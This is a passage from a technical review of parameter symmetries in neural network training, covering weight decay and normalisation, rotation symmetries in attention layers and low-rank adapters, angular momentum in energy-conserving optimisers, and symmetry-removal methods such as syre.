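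*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) extends the calculation to other optimisers by treating training as a random walk. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the penalty to the gradient. Its step size is nearly independent of the gradient's size, so a vector of C weights has an equilibrium norm of √(ηC/(2λ)). Each step then rotates the vector by √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)), where β is the momentum coefficient. For η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, this is about 0.003 radians. The predictions agreed with measurements on ResNet-50 and on a small GPT-2 language model modified to make its weights scale-invariant.

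If we add the penalty to the gradient in Adam, the equilibrium angle depends on the gradient's size, so different layers turn at different speeds. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Kosson and colleagues found that the fastest layer turned about 30 times as fast as the slowest. Accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with AdamW, and forcing all layers to turn at the same speed roughly closed the gap.

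More recently, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They trained a language model twice with AdamW, first with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, then with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The product ηλ is the same in both runs, so the weights should turn equally fast, but their norm should be twice as large in the second. The loss curves nearly overlapped, and the norms of the measured attention matrices were roughly twice as large in the second run.

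### A symmetric loss with an asymmetric learning rule

The norm grows even without a penalty, so something other than the penalty must be breaking the symmetry. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, trace this to the learning rule. A Taylor expansion of one step of gradient descent gives, to first order in the step size,

(η/2)ẅ + ẇ = −∇L(w),

where dots denote derivatives with respect to time. This is the equation of motion of a particle with mass η/2 and friction, for which the loss is the potential energy. The kinetic energy is proportional to ‖ẇ‖². Shifting or rotating a path doesn't change the particle's speed, but doubling the size of the path doubles the speed and quadruples the kinetic energy. Scaling is therefore a symmetry of the potential energy but not of the kinetic energy. Tanaka and Kunin call this kinetic symmetry breaking. As η goes to zero, the mass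 vanishes and the norm becomes constant again.

They then separate the motion into a norm and a direction. The direction follows the same kind of equation, but with the gradient divided by ‖w‖². Without momentum, the norm satisfies

‖w(t)‖⁴ = e^(−4λt)‖w(0)‖⁴ + 2η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−4λ(t−s)) G(s)² ds,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. For constant G, this approaches the equilibrium value ηG²/(2λ).

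So ‖w‖² is the square root of a weighted sum of past squared gradients, in which older gradients count for less. The optimiser RMSProp divides its steps by a quantity of the same form. A normalisation layer therefore gives plain SGD an adaptive step size, and weight decay determines how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. However, RMSProp normally keeps a separate average for every weight, whereas here all the weights that scale together share one.

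Tanaka and Kunin calculate that a momentum coefficient of 0.9 strengthens the gradient term under the integral 1,900-fold, assuming that the gradient changes slowly from step to step. If successive batch gradients are independent, as Kosson and colleagues assume in their formulas, the factor is only 100. The smaller factor better fits the ResNet-50 measurements of Wan and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between each new gradient and the accumulated momentum.

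To test whether the adaptive step size is useful, Tanaka and Kunin trained VGG-11, an image classifier with batch normalisation, on Tiny ImageNet. In some runs they reset the norm of every convolutional filter to its initial value after each step. The resets made almost no difference at a step size of about 0.001, which is consistent with the theory that the adaptation disappears for small steps. At about 0.03, the networks without resets reached higher test accuracy. This advantage also depended on momentum.

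### Training on a sphere

Resetting the norm after every step selects one point from each ray, so the zero mode disappears and the loss can have isolated minima again. However, each symmetry requires its own constraint. A batch-normalised layer with k units has k independent scale factors, so fixing the norm of its whole weight matrix removes only one of the k flat directions.

In Tanaka and Kunin's experiment, fixing the norm also removed the adaptive step size. Kosson and colleagues avoid this by also controlling the update. They keep the norm of each unit's weights constant and rotate the weights, on average, by the angle AdamW would rotate them at equilibrium. The table gives results with AdamW's original settings.

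| Task and network | Measure | AdamW | AdamW without weight decay | Fixed norm and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer | Accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Web text, GPT-2 with 124M weights | Loss (lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| German–English translation, small transformer | BLEU score | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

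In the translation task, weight decay was so weak that ordinary AdamW never reached equilibrium. The equilibrium angle was therefore much too small, and light tuning raised the score to 34.7. Tuning also raised the vision transformer's score to 72.5%. Controlling the angle seems to be enough to get the benefit of weight decay in these networks.

Language models trained this way have since done better than their AdamW baselines. *nGPT* (2024) introduced a transformer that keeps its weight vectors and hidden states at norm 1, and reported that it needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, used an approximate normalisation that takes less compute. They measured 40% faster convergence than a standard GPT with normalised attention inputs, while adding less than 3% to the running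 time. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, scaled nGPT to 30 billion parameters and matched the loss of an unnormalised model while using about half as much training text. Their recipe also changes the step-size schedule and the optimiser, and they did not test the components exhaustively, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the fixed norms.

Wen and colleagues' Hyperball method changes only the optimiser. It fixes the norm R of each weight matrix, takes a step of length ηR in the direction given by Adam or another optimiser, and scales the result back to norm R. Wen and colleagues mostly combine it with Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of an update equal. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling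 under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) builds on Hyperball and reports 1.58 times the compute efficiency of a Muon baseline at its largest budget. It also proves that weight decay has no first-order effect when the norm is fixed this way, because scaling back to norm R undoes the shrinking.

Most weight matrices in a transformer are only approximately scale-invariant, so fixing their norms could in principle restrict what the network can compute. Wen and colleagues point out that the learned gain of a preceding normalisation layer can supply the matrix's scale instead. Researchers still disagree about whether this is sufficient. *Learnable Multipliers* (Falcon LLM Team, 2026) argues that the equilibrium norm is a harmful artefact of noise and weight decay, and that models improve when they learn the scale of each matrix, row and column.

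*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas by training the direction on a sphere and learning separate row and column scales. In controlled tests on a 181-million-parameter model, fixing the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix gave nearly identical losses, and learning the scales clearly improved results further. On larger models that use only some of their weights for each word, the method reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute.

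Fixed norms also make the learning-rate schedule more important. In ordinary training, growing weights reduce the effective learning rate even while η stays constant. Weights on the sphere cannot grow, so this decrease disappears. Hägele and colleagues found that, with fixed norms, a common schedule that holds η constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end did much worse than a steady linear decrease. Removing the usual warm-up period of small initial steps lowered the final loss.

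### The shift symmetry of softmax

A language model's last layer has a different continuous symmetry. For each word or word fragment i in the vocabulary, the layer stores a vector eᵢ and computes the score eᵢ·h, where h is the final hidden state. Adding the same vector u to every eᵢ adds u·h to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, just as an equal shift of the output biases does. If h has 1,024 components, this symmetry gives the Hessian 1,024 zero modes at every setting of the weights.

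An L2 penalty works here, as it did for the output biases, because the orbit is a plane rather than a ray and so has a point closest to the origin. At that point, the vectors eᵢ average to zero.

The gradient identity implies that the gradients for the vectors eᵢ sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes their average. Adam does change it, because it scales the gradients differently for different words, so here too the learning rule breaks a symmetry of the loss. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this uneven scaling as the reason the vectors drift together away from the origin.

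The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large scores make rounding errors worse. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one word with a score of 128.5 and ten with scores of 128. The first word should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its score to 128 reduces that to 0.091.

One remedy is to subtract the average vector from every eᵢ after each step, which changes neither the loss nor the gradients for the rest of the network. The more common remedy, z-loss, adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. Adding a constant *a* to every score also adds *a* to log Z, as *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows, so z-loss breaks the symmetry.

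Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these remedies at seven step sizes by measuring how far the loss rose, on average, above its best value. For their largest model, with 221 million parameters, the average excess was 0.41 without any remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss and 0.06 with centring.

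## Attention layers and low-rank adapters: rotations between paired matrices

The attention layers of a transformer have much of the continuous symmetry of a deep linear network. They contain pairs of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, so the output depends on each pair only through its product. Low-rank adapters, which are used to retrain large networks with less compute and memory, are also pairs of this kind.

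Rotating such a pair does not change what the network computes. It is less clear whether the rotations slow training, and the main evidence comes from small models.

### Two products in every head

A transformer represents each word fragment, or token, by a vector x. An attention layer passes information between tokens through several parallel units called heads. Each head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x for every token. Up to a constant factor, the score between tokens i and j is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key:

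(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

A softmax turns the scores for token i into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The head then outputs

W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = (W_O W_V) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and the rest of the calculation depends on W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V. If queries have d components, then for any invertible d×d matrix M we can replace W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K without changing the output. Likewise, we can use a separate invertible matrix N to replace W_V by NW_V and W_O by W_O N⁻¹. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that, for almost all weights, these changes of basis and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a standard attention layer.

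Each pair therefore has d² generators. The small language model GPT-2 124M has 12 layers of 12 heads with d = 64, so at a typical stationary point it has 4,096 flat directions per pair and 1,179,648 in total. That total equals about 1% of all the model's weights and 1/24 of those in its attention layers. This attention-layer share would be larger with fewer, wider heads. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) notes that half of the weights are redundant in a layer with a single head as wide as its input.

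A key bias adds another flat direction for each of its components, because it shifts all of a query token's attention scores by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

The formulas so far ignore the order of the tokens. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each x before the first layer, which doesn't affect the symmetry. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead, which puts a matrix between the query and the key:

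(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ R(τ) (W_K xⱼ),

where τ is the distance between the tokens. R(τ) groups the components into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to τ, with a different frequency for each pair.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes of basis preserve the attention scores under rotary position embeddings. If we multiply W_Q by M and W_K by N, the scores stay the same only if MᵀR(τ)N = R(τ) for every distance τ. Setting τ = 0 gives N = (M⁻¹)ᵀ, as before. For the other distances, N must also commute with every R(τ). If all the frequencies differ, N can only rotate and scale each pair of components separately.

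That leaves two generators for each of the 32 component pairs in a head with d = 64, so the query–key pair has 64 flat directions instead of 4,096. The value–output pair still has 4,096, because RoPE doesn't act on it. Tran and colleagues prove that this list is complete too. They argue that having less symmetry lets RoPE attention represent more functions with the same number of weights, which may help explain RoPE's popularity.

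Many models also save memory by letting several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in each sharing group must use the same change of basis. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) derives this constraint for rotations in attention layers without RoPE. For example, a layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups has 8 independent sets of query–key rotations instead of 32.

One simple symmetry remains after both changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that we can still multiply the queries by a positive number c and divide the keys by c. As in ReLU networks, this changes the size of the gradients, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the network computes the same function. The same rescaling works outside attention, in the gated units of Llama-style models. These units multiply a linear signal by a gate, so we can scale up the weights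 of the linear signal and scale down the outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the gate.

### Why gradient descent respects only the rotations

Suppose two networks differ by a change of basis M, and both take one gradient step with the same step size. The second network's query matrix is MW_Q, but its gradient is (M⁻¹)ᵀ times the first network's gradient. The networks stay equivalent only if M = (M⁻¹)ᵀ, which means M is a rotation or a reflection. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only adds up gradients.

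Each pair of matrices with d = 64 has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 independent rotations. The other 2,080 symmetry generators stretch the space of queries and keys, and the optimiser's updates are not equivariant under them. GPT-2 124M has 144 heads with two pairs each, giving 2,016 × 2 × 144 = 580,608 independent rotations. An L2 penalty preserves these rotations, as it does in deep linear networks.

Adam doesn't preserve the rotation symmetry either, because it scales each weight's step separately. SOAP, a newer optimiser, applies a similar method in a basis computed from the gradients. If the weights rotate, this basis roughly rotates with them.

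### Angular momentum

Gradient flow conserves one quantity for each of the 2,080 stretches of a query–key pair. These quantities are the independent entries of W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ. Gradient flow has no such conserved quantity for the rotations, but when the optimiser has momentum, angular momentum is conserved for them too.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the last step, g the gradient and β the momentum coefficient, so that the next step is p′ = βp − ηg. The generator of a rotation has the form Ωθ, where Ω is antisymmetric. Define the angular momentum as J = p·Ωθ. After the step, it is

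J′ = p′·Ω(θ + p′) = p′·Ωθ = βJ.

The term p′·Ωp′ is zero because Ω is antisymmetric, and g·Ωθ is zero by the gradient identity. So J shrinks by the factor β at every step, even with minibatches, and stays at zero if it starts there. Under the rescaling of the two-weight network, by contrast, old steps acquired a component along the orbit as the generator changed direction.

Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, argue that angular momentum is a serious obstacle for an optimiser without friction, such as Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which treats the weights as a particle that never loses energy. In ECD's simplest form, the particle's mass grows as the loss falls, so it slows down in regions of low loss and spends most of its time there. ECD stores one extra number per weight, compared with Adam's two, but ECD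 had performed poorly on transformers. Equation 9 of the paper, which defines the query–key rotation, prints W_O where it should have W_Q.

If the energy is fixed, any motion along an orbit takes speed away from the directions that lower the loss. For example, if a particle with speed 1 in the circular valley (x² + y² − 1)² moves sideways at speed 0.8, it moves towards the valley floor at only 0.6. In ordinary gradient descent with momentum, friction removes 99% of the angular momentum in 90 steps when β = 0.95, but ECD has no friction to remove the sideways motion.

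Silverstein and colleagues describe a second problem: ECD relies on chaotic motion to explore the loss surface, but every conserved quantity restricts where the particle can go. Users can add small random turns to help the particle explore, but these turns also create angular momentum.

### Biases that training cannot rotate

Silverstein and colleagues break the rotations by adding biases to the queries and values:

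q = W_Q x + b_Q and v = W_V x + b_V.

The program draws new random biases for every batch, and training never adjusts them. The query bias adds b_Q·(W_K xⱼ) to the attention score. Rotating W_Q and W_K together changes this term unless the rotation leaves b_Q unchanged.

A single fixed bias would break only part of the rotational symmetry. In three dimensions, an object with one fixed axis can still spin around that axis. In 64 dimensions, fixing one direction removes only 63 of the 2,016 independent rotations and leaves the 1,953 that act perpendicular to it. Removing all the rotations takes 63 independent directions, and removing the last reflection takes a 64th. Drawing a new bias for each batch provides these directions over the course of training. After training, the network uses only the mean biases, so the 1,953 rotations of each query–key pair become symmetries again.

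The distribution of the biases also affects whether the average loss keeps its rotational symmetry. The query biases have a mean of 0.5 in every component, and their standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.15 across the 64 components. The value biases have the same standard deviation in every component. In the runs where their mean is also zero, a rotated value bias is exactly as likely as the original, so rotating the value–output pair changes the loss on each batch but not the average loss. Zhao and colleagues call this a distribution symmetry. The average loss keeps all 2,016 of these rotations per head, for the same reason that equal springs did not stop the two-atom molecule from rotating.

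The random value biases do break the stretches, because they disturb the output less when W_O is small. In this respect they act like an L2 penalty.

If training could adjust the biases, the full symmetry would return, because rotating b_Q together with W_Q and W_K leaves every score unchanged. Similarly, rotating b_V together with the value and output matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged. Learned biases can therefore serve as a control, because they give the network the same extra terms without breaking the symmetry.

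### Results on GPT-2

Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 124M on 500 million tokens of educational web text, or about four tokens per weight. Their models used PReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better). The first two columns show the better of two random seeds, with a mean value bias of zero. The learned biases started near 0.5.

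| Optimiser | No biases | Resampled biases | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | 3.00 |

Resampled biases hurt AdamW and helped the three optimisers that at least roughly respect the rotations, as the theory suggests. The gain for ECD is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. In another set of runs, with a mean value bias of 0.5, it was between 0.41 and 0.57 for all four seeds. Most of the gain depended on the value bias. With one seed, the query bias alone lowered the loss from 3.93 to 3.75, and adding the value bias lowered it to 3.36.

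But the results with learned biases cast doubt on this explanation. Learned biases restore the symmetry, yet ECD does almost equally well with learned and resampled biases, and SGD with momentum and AdamW do much better with learned ones. Silverstein and colleagues accept that, for optimisers that do about equally well with both, the benefit may come mainly from having biases at all. They still see an advantage for resampled biases in ECD's first-guess accuracy on logic puzzles, which was 33% compared with 7% for learned biases, but the test had only 14 puzzles.

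The choice of activation function is a second reason for doubt. When Silverstein and colleagues replaced PReLU with GELU, a smooth function more common in GPT-2, the average gain for ECD fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Even that small gain is biased upward, because it compares the best of two or three symmetry-breaking variants with a single symmetric run for each seed. GELU alone lowered the symmetric loss from 3.88 to 3.17, more than the biases ever did. The rotations in the attention layers are the same with either function, so they can't be the main reason ECD did badly with PReLU. The pattern across optimisers also disappeared. In the one seed tested with GELU, breaking the symmetry slightly helped AdamW and ECD and made almost no difference to SOAP and SGD with momentum.

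The measurements of angular momentum don't fit the theory well either. The main ECD runs started with velocity along the gradient and used no random turns, so their angular momentum should have stayed at zero. But by the end of training, rotation made up 14% of the velocity in the value–output matrices and 0.4% in the query–key matrices. Silverstein and colleagues suggest that numerical errors caused this buildup. Even the 14% share leaves √(1 − 0.14²), or 99%, of the speed for useful directions, because the squares of perpendicular velocity components add.

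ECD's conservation law doesn't explain the rotation either. The version in these experiments moves at constant speed and conserves the rotational speed multiplied by a factor that grows as the loss F falls, roughly as (F − 2)⁻⁵⁰. If the loss falls from 4.5 to 4.0, exact conservation would reduce the rotational speed about 70,000-fold. In the experiment, the rotational share of the velocity rose throughout training. It didn't fall after the symmetry was broken either, but rotations then affect the loss, so they are no longer wasted motion.

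Silverstein and colleagues gave SGD with momentum a non-zero initial velocity so that it would start with angular momentum. Without this velocity, the symmetric network reached almost the same loss, 3.85. This agrees with the formula J′ = βJ, and it means that initial angular momentum can't explain the improvement of 0.17 from resampled biases.

These results show that biases help ECD train one kind of small transformer, but they don't establish that conserved angular momentum was the problem. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge their small samples and modest scale, and leave larger models to future work.

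### What the query bias does to attention

Apart from any effect on flat directions, a query bias multiplies the unnormalised attention weight of a token with key k by e^(b_Q·k), ignoring the constant factor in the score. The network can therefore learn to favour certain tokens by aligning their keys with the mean bias.

Silverstein and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the mean bias and each token's key. In ECD models with PReLU, the most aligned tokens had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.49 in symmetric models. In one head of the first layer, the top tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", while the bottom ones were word fragments such as "oll" and "rim". All 12 ECD models they analysed favoured words that start sentences.

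This didn't clearly improve performance on the logic puzzles. Across the 12 models, the share of puzzles with the right answer among the top five guesses rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, which Silverstein and colleagues say is not statistically significant. With GELU, one puzzle accounts for 7.1 points, so the average gain is less than one puzzle.

### Removing the redundancy instead

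In *Toward manifest relationality in transformers via symmetry reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) object that a preferred direction may hide structure in what the network learns. They propose working with quantities that rotations don't change, such as the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. Their proposal is mathematical and includes no experiments.

Storing the product of W_Q and W_K takes more memory than storing the two matrices separately. For one head of GPT-2 124M, the two matrices have 98,304 entries together, while their product has 589,824. The product also needs a constraint to keep its rank at most 64, which the two factors satisfy automatically.

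François and Ravera also consider keeping the factors and removing the part of each update that lies along an orbit, which applies the projection method from chemistry to the optimiser step. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* gives the procedure for rotations. An update (U_Q, U_K) has no rotational part exactly when U_QW_Qᵀ + U_KW_Kᵀ is symmetric. If it isn't symmetric, solving a linear equation for one antisymmetric d×d matrix gives the correction. Plain gradients already meet this condition, so the projection is needed only for optimisers such as Adam.

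### Sharpness in transformers

The attention symmetries also complicate the dispute about flat minima, which began with the rescaling of ReLU networks. Adaptive sharpness, a common measure, accounts for rescaling by allowing larger changes to larger weights and recording the highest loss within that range. But a general change of basis mixes the weights, so two equivalent transformers can still have different adaptive sharpness. Earlier studies had found that sharpness is a poor predictor of how well transformers generalise, and Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the symmetry adaptive sharpness leaves unaccounted for was the cause.

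Their measure, geodesic sharpness, changes the definition of distance. For a pair of matrices G and H that enter only through GHᵀ, they measure the size of a change (X, Y) by

trace[(GᵀG)⁻¹XᵀX + (HᵀH)⁻¹YᵀY].

This value stays the same if we apply a change of basis to both the weights and the perturbation. Da Silva and colleagues then consider only perturbations perpendicular to the orbit, and follow geodesics, the straightest paths under this definition of distance.

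In the two-weight network, the squared size of a perturbation is (δa/a)² + (δb/b)². A perturbation perpendicular to the orbit changes both weights by the same percentage. The geodesic multiplies both weights by e^s, so ab becomes e^(2s)ab, and the sharpness measured along it is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With a distance limit of 0.1, this sharpness is 0.0115. Following a straight line instead gives the adaptive sharpness, 0.0107. The two measures differ little here because the only symmetry is rescaling.

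For attention layers, no formula for the geodesics is known, so da Silva and colleagues use an approximation that includes the curvature of the path. They also test a second definition of distance, which weights changes in each matrix by the size of the other and takes less computation. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of models matches their ranking by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. For the diagonal linear networks, whose only continuous symmetry is rescaling, the gap is the test loss. The numbers are Kendall correlations, which are 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

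| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first distance | Geodesic, second distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness gives a stronger correlation than adaptive sharpness in every case. For BERT, adaptive sharpness shows essentially no correlation. For the vision transformers, a correlation of −0.71 means that the two rankings put about 85% of pairs in opposite orders.

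But the correlation surprisingly changes sign between tasks. On ImageNet, the sharper models generalised better, whereas on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the flatter ones did. Miyagawa's theorem about flatness on the quotient would suggest that flatter models generalise better on every task. The theorem only limits how large the error can be, so the ImageNet result doesn't contradict it, but the result shows that flatness can rank real models in the wrong order even after the symmetry is removed. Someone with a new task would not know whether to prefer the sharper or the flatter model, and Da Silva and colleagues say that the changing sign limits the measure as a predictive tool.

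The models in each group are also closely related. The vision transformers all come from one pretrained network, fine-tuned with different settings, and the language models all come from BERT. The correlations may be weaker for networks with less in common.

### Low-rank adapters

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small correction to it:

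W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, fewer than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

The loss depends on A and B only through their product BA, so replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, for any invertible r×r matrix R, leaves it unchanged. With r = 16, this gives 256 flat directions. These are a tiny share of the adapter's parameter dimensions, but which A and B we choose for a given product has a large effect on training.

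Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W + BA. The gradients for the factors are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. To first order, one gradient step changes the product by

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

This depends on AᵀA and BBᵀ separately, and they change with R unless R is a rotation or reflection. Training usually starts with B = 0 and a random A, so the adapter initially does nothing, whatever the size of A. But the size of A affects even the first step. If we double A, the first gradient step changes the adapted matrix four times as much. With Adam the factor is two, because its first step for B has the same size either way.

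*LoRA Done RITE* (2024) calls an optimiser "transformation-invariant" if its updates change BA in the same way for all pairs of factors B and A with the same product. It shows that most existing optimisers lack this property when applied to LoRA, and argues that this makes learning inefficient.

One way to get the property is scaled gradient descent, which corrects each factor's gradient using the other factor:

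ΔB = −ηGAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ and ΔA = −η(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀG.

To first order, the product then changes by −η(GP_A + P_B G), where P_A projects onto the row space of A and P_B onto the column space of B. These spaces are the same for all equivalent factors. When A and B are single numbers, the update is exactly path-SGD on the two-weight network.

A 2×2 example shows the differences. Suppose BA and G are both the identity matrix, so the loss has the same slope in both diagonal entries of BA. The table gives the first-order change in these entries, divided by −η, for three equivalent choices of factors. The off-diagonal entries don't change.

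| Factors | Gradient descent | Adam, first step | Scaled gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both the identity | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2 and 2 |
| First row of A times 10, first column of B divided by 10 | 100.01 and 2 | 10.1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

The rotation does not affect gradient descent, but the rescaling affects it strongly. In the last row, gradient descent changes one entry 50 times as fast as the other, although the loss has the same slope in both. Adam is less sensitive to the rescaling, but the rotation affects it too.

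Combining scaled gradient descent with Adam loses the invariance again, because Adam rescales each entry separately. *AltLoRA* (2025) repeats this observation from *LoRA Done RITE* but takes a different approach based on alternating projections. It proves that its updates are transformation invariant even with momentum, because the projections depend only on the row and column spaces.

*LoRA-TSD* (2026) instead computes the update for the full matrix first, then solves for the factor updates ΔB and ΔA. Like Muon, it targets an update with equal singular values. Small changes to A and B generally can't produce such an update, so the algorithm alternates between equalising the singular values and projecting onto the changes that the factors can produce. In the 2×2 example, both diagonal entries would change by 1 in every row of the table.

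These formulas use the inverse of BᵀB, which doesn't exist at the usual starting point B = 0. Adding a small multiple of the identity to BᵀB makes it invertible, but the modified rule is exactly invariant only under rotations and reflections. Alternatively, one can update B alone until BᵀB has an inverse. Even then, while B is small, the update for A can be very large, as it was for path-SGD when both weights started near zero.

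## Random offsets and frozen weights: removing symmetries from a whole network

Most of the remedies so far start from a list of the network's symmetries, which may be incomplete for a large network. Two methods try to remove symmetries from any architecture without such a list. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) introduces syre (short for "symmetry removal"), which makes weight decay pull the weights towards a random point instead of zero. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) proposes freezing some of the weights at random values or changing the activation function.

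Because of symmetries, training can switch off hidden units or turn them into copies of one another, and gradient descent can't reverse this. Syre targets this problem rather than flatness.

### How a reflection traps the weights

If a reflection of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, then at any point the reflection leaves fixed, the gradient has no component along the reversed directions. Gradient descent that starts at a fixed point therefore stays within the set of fixed points, and so does SGD if the loss of every training example has the symmetry. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves this for reflections that reverse any number of directions.

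In the two-weight network, changing the sign of both weights is such a reflection, and its "mirror" is the origin. The hidden unit is dead there, because its output and gradient are both zero. Swapping two hidden units is also a reflection. Its mirror contains the weight settings where the two units are identical, and gradient descent keeps them identical. If a reflection reverses r of a network's n weight directions, a network on the mirror trains exactly like a smaller one with n − r weights.

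Ziyin points out that these traps come from reflection symmetries, not from the continuity of a symmetry. Rotation symmetry in linear layers usually comes with reflections, so it creates traps. The scaling symmetry of weights before a normalisation layer allows only positive factors, so it creates none. The scaling symmetry of ReLU units also allows only positive factors, but a ReLU unit whose weights are all zero still can't recover because its gradient is zero.

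### Weight decay leads to sparsity and low rank

Projecting the weights onto a mirror through the origin reduces their norm, so weight decay favours the mirror. In the two-weight network, the origin is the only minimum once the penalty coefficient λ exceeds 1. By contrast, a single weight w with loss ½(w − 1)² and penalty ½λw² has its minimum at 1/(1 + λ), which is never zero.

For a given product p = ab, the smallest possible value of ½λ(a² + b²) is λ|p|. Minimising the penalised loss is therefore the same as minimising

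½(p − 1)² + λ|p|.

The absolute value has a corner at zero, so p stays at exactly zero unless the slope of the loss there exceeds λ. The lasso, a standard method for removing unneeded variables from a regression, uses the same penalty. Rescaling symmetry thus makes an L2 penalty produce sparse solutions.

Rotation symmetry leads to low rank in a similar way. For a product UV of two matrices, the smallest possible L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values of UV. If the loss is ½‖UV − M‖² and the hidden layer is wide enough, the penalty lowers each singular value of M by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. For example, if M has singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the network learns a matrix with singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Once both factors are zero along a direction in the hidden layer, their gradients are also zero along it, so the rank can't recover.

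### Noise can lead to the same traps

SGD can end at a saddle even without weight decay. Suppose the target in the two-weight network is 6 or −4 with equal probability, so the average is 1, and SGD uses one example at a time with a step size of 0.1. Near the origin, a step with target y multiplies a + b by 1 + 0.1y, which is 1.6 or 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies a + b by 0.96 and a − b by 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. Both quantities shrink in the long run, so SGD converges to the origin. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies a + b by 1.1 at every step near the origin, so it escapes the saddle.

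In general, according to Ziyin, the weights converge to the mirror if the average logarithm of these factors is negative. For small steps, this happens roughly when

η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

where h is the curvature across the mirror for a random batch and E denotes the average. In the example, the threshold is 2/26, or 0.077. Larger batches make h less variable and so raise the threshold.

Ziyin tested this on a linear regression with 200 inputs, trained by SGD without weight decay. Ordinary regression never gave sparse solutions, but when each weight was a product of two numbers, larger step sizes gave sparser solutions. For a product of two 200×200 matrices, stronger noise gave lower rank. The rank stayed full when Ziyin added the identity to each matrix, which was meant to remove the rotation symmetry. But adding a constant to the weights doesn't change how SGD moves them, so without weight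 decay it only moves the starting point further from the trap and leaves the loss as symmetric as before.

These traps may also contribute to loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually loses the ability to learn. In Ziyin's experiment with ten regression tasks, the number of dead weights grew steadily in the model with products but not in ordinary regression. Adding weak noise to the gradient stopped the growth.

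### Moving the centre of the penalty

Syre draws a random offset θ₀ once and trains on

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the original loss. If we write φ = θ + θ₀ for the weights that the network actually uses, this becomes

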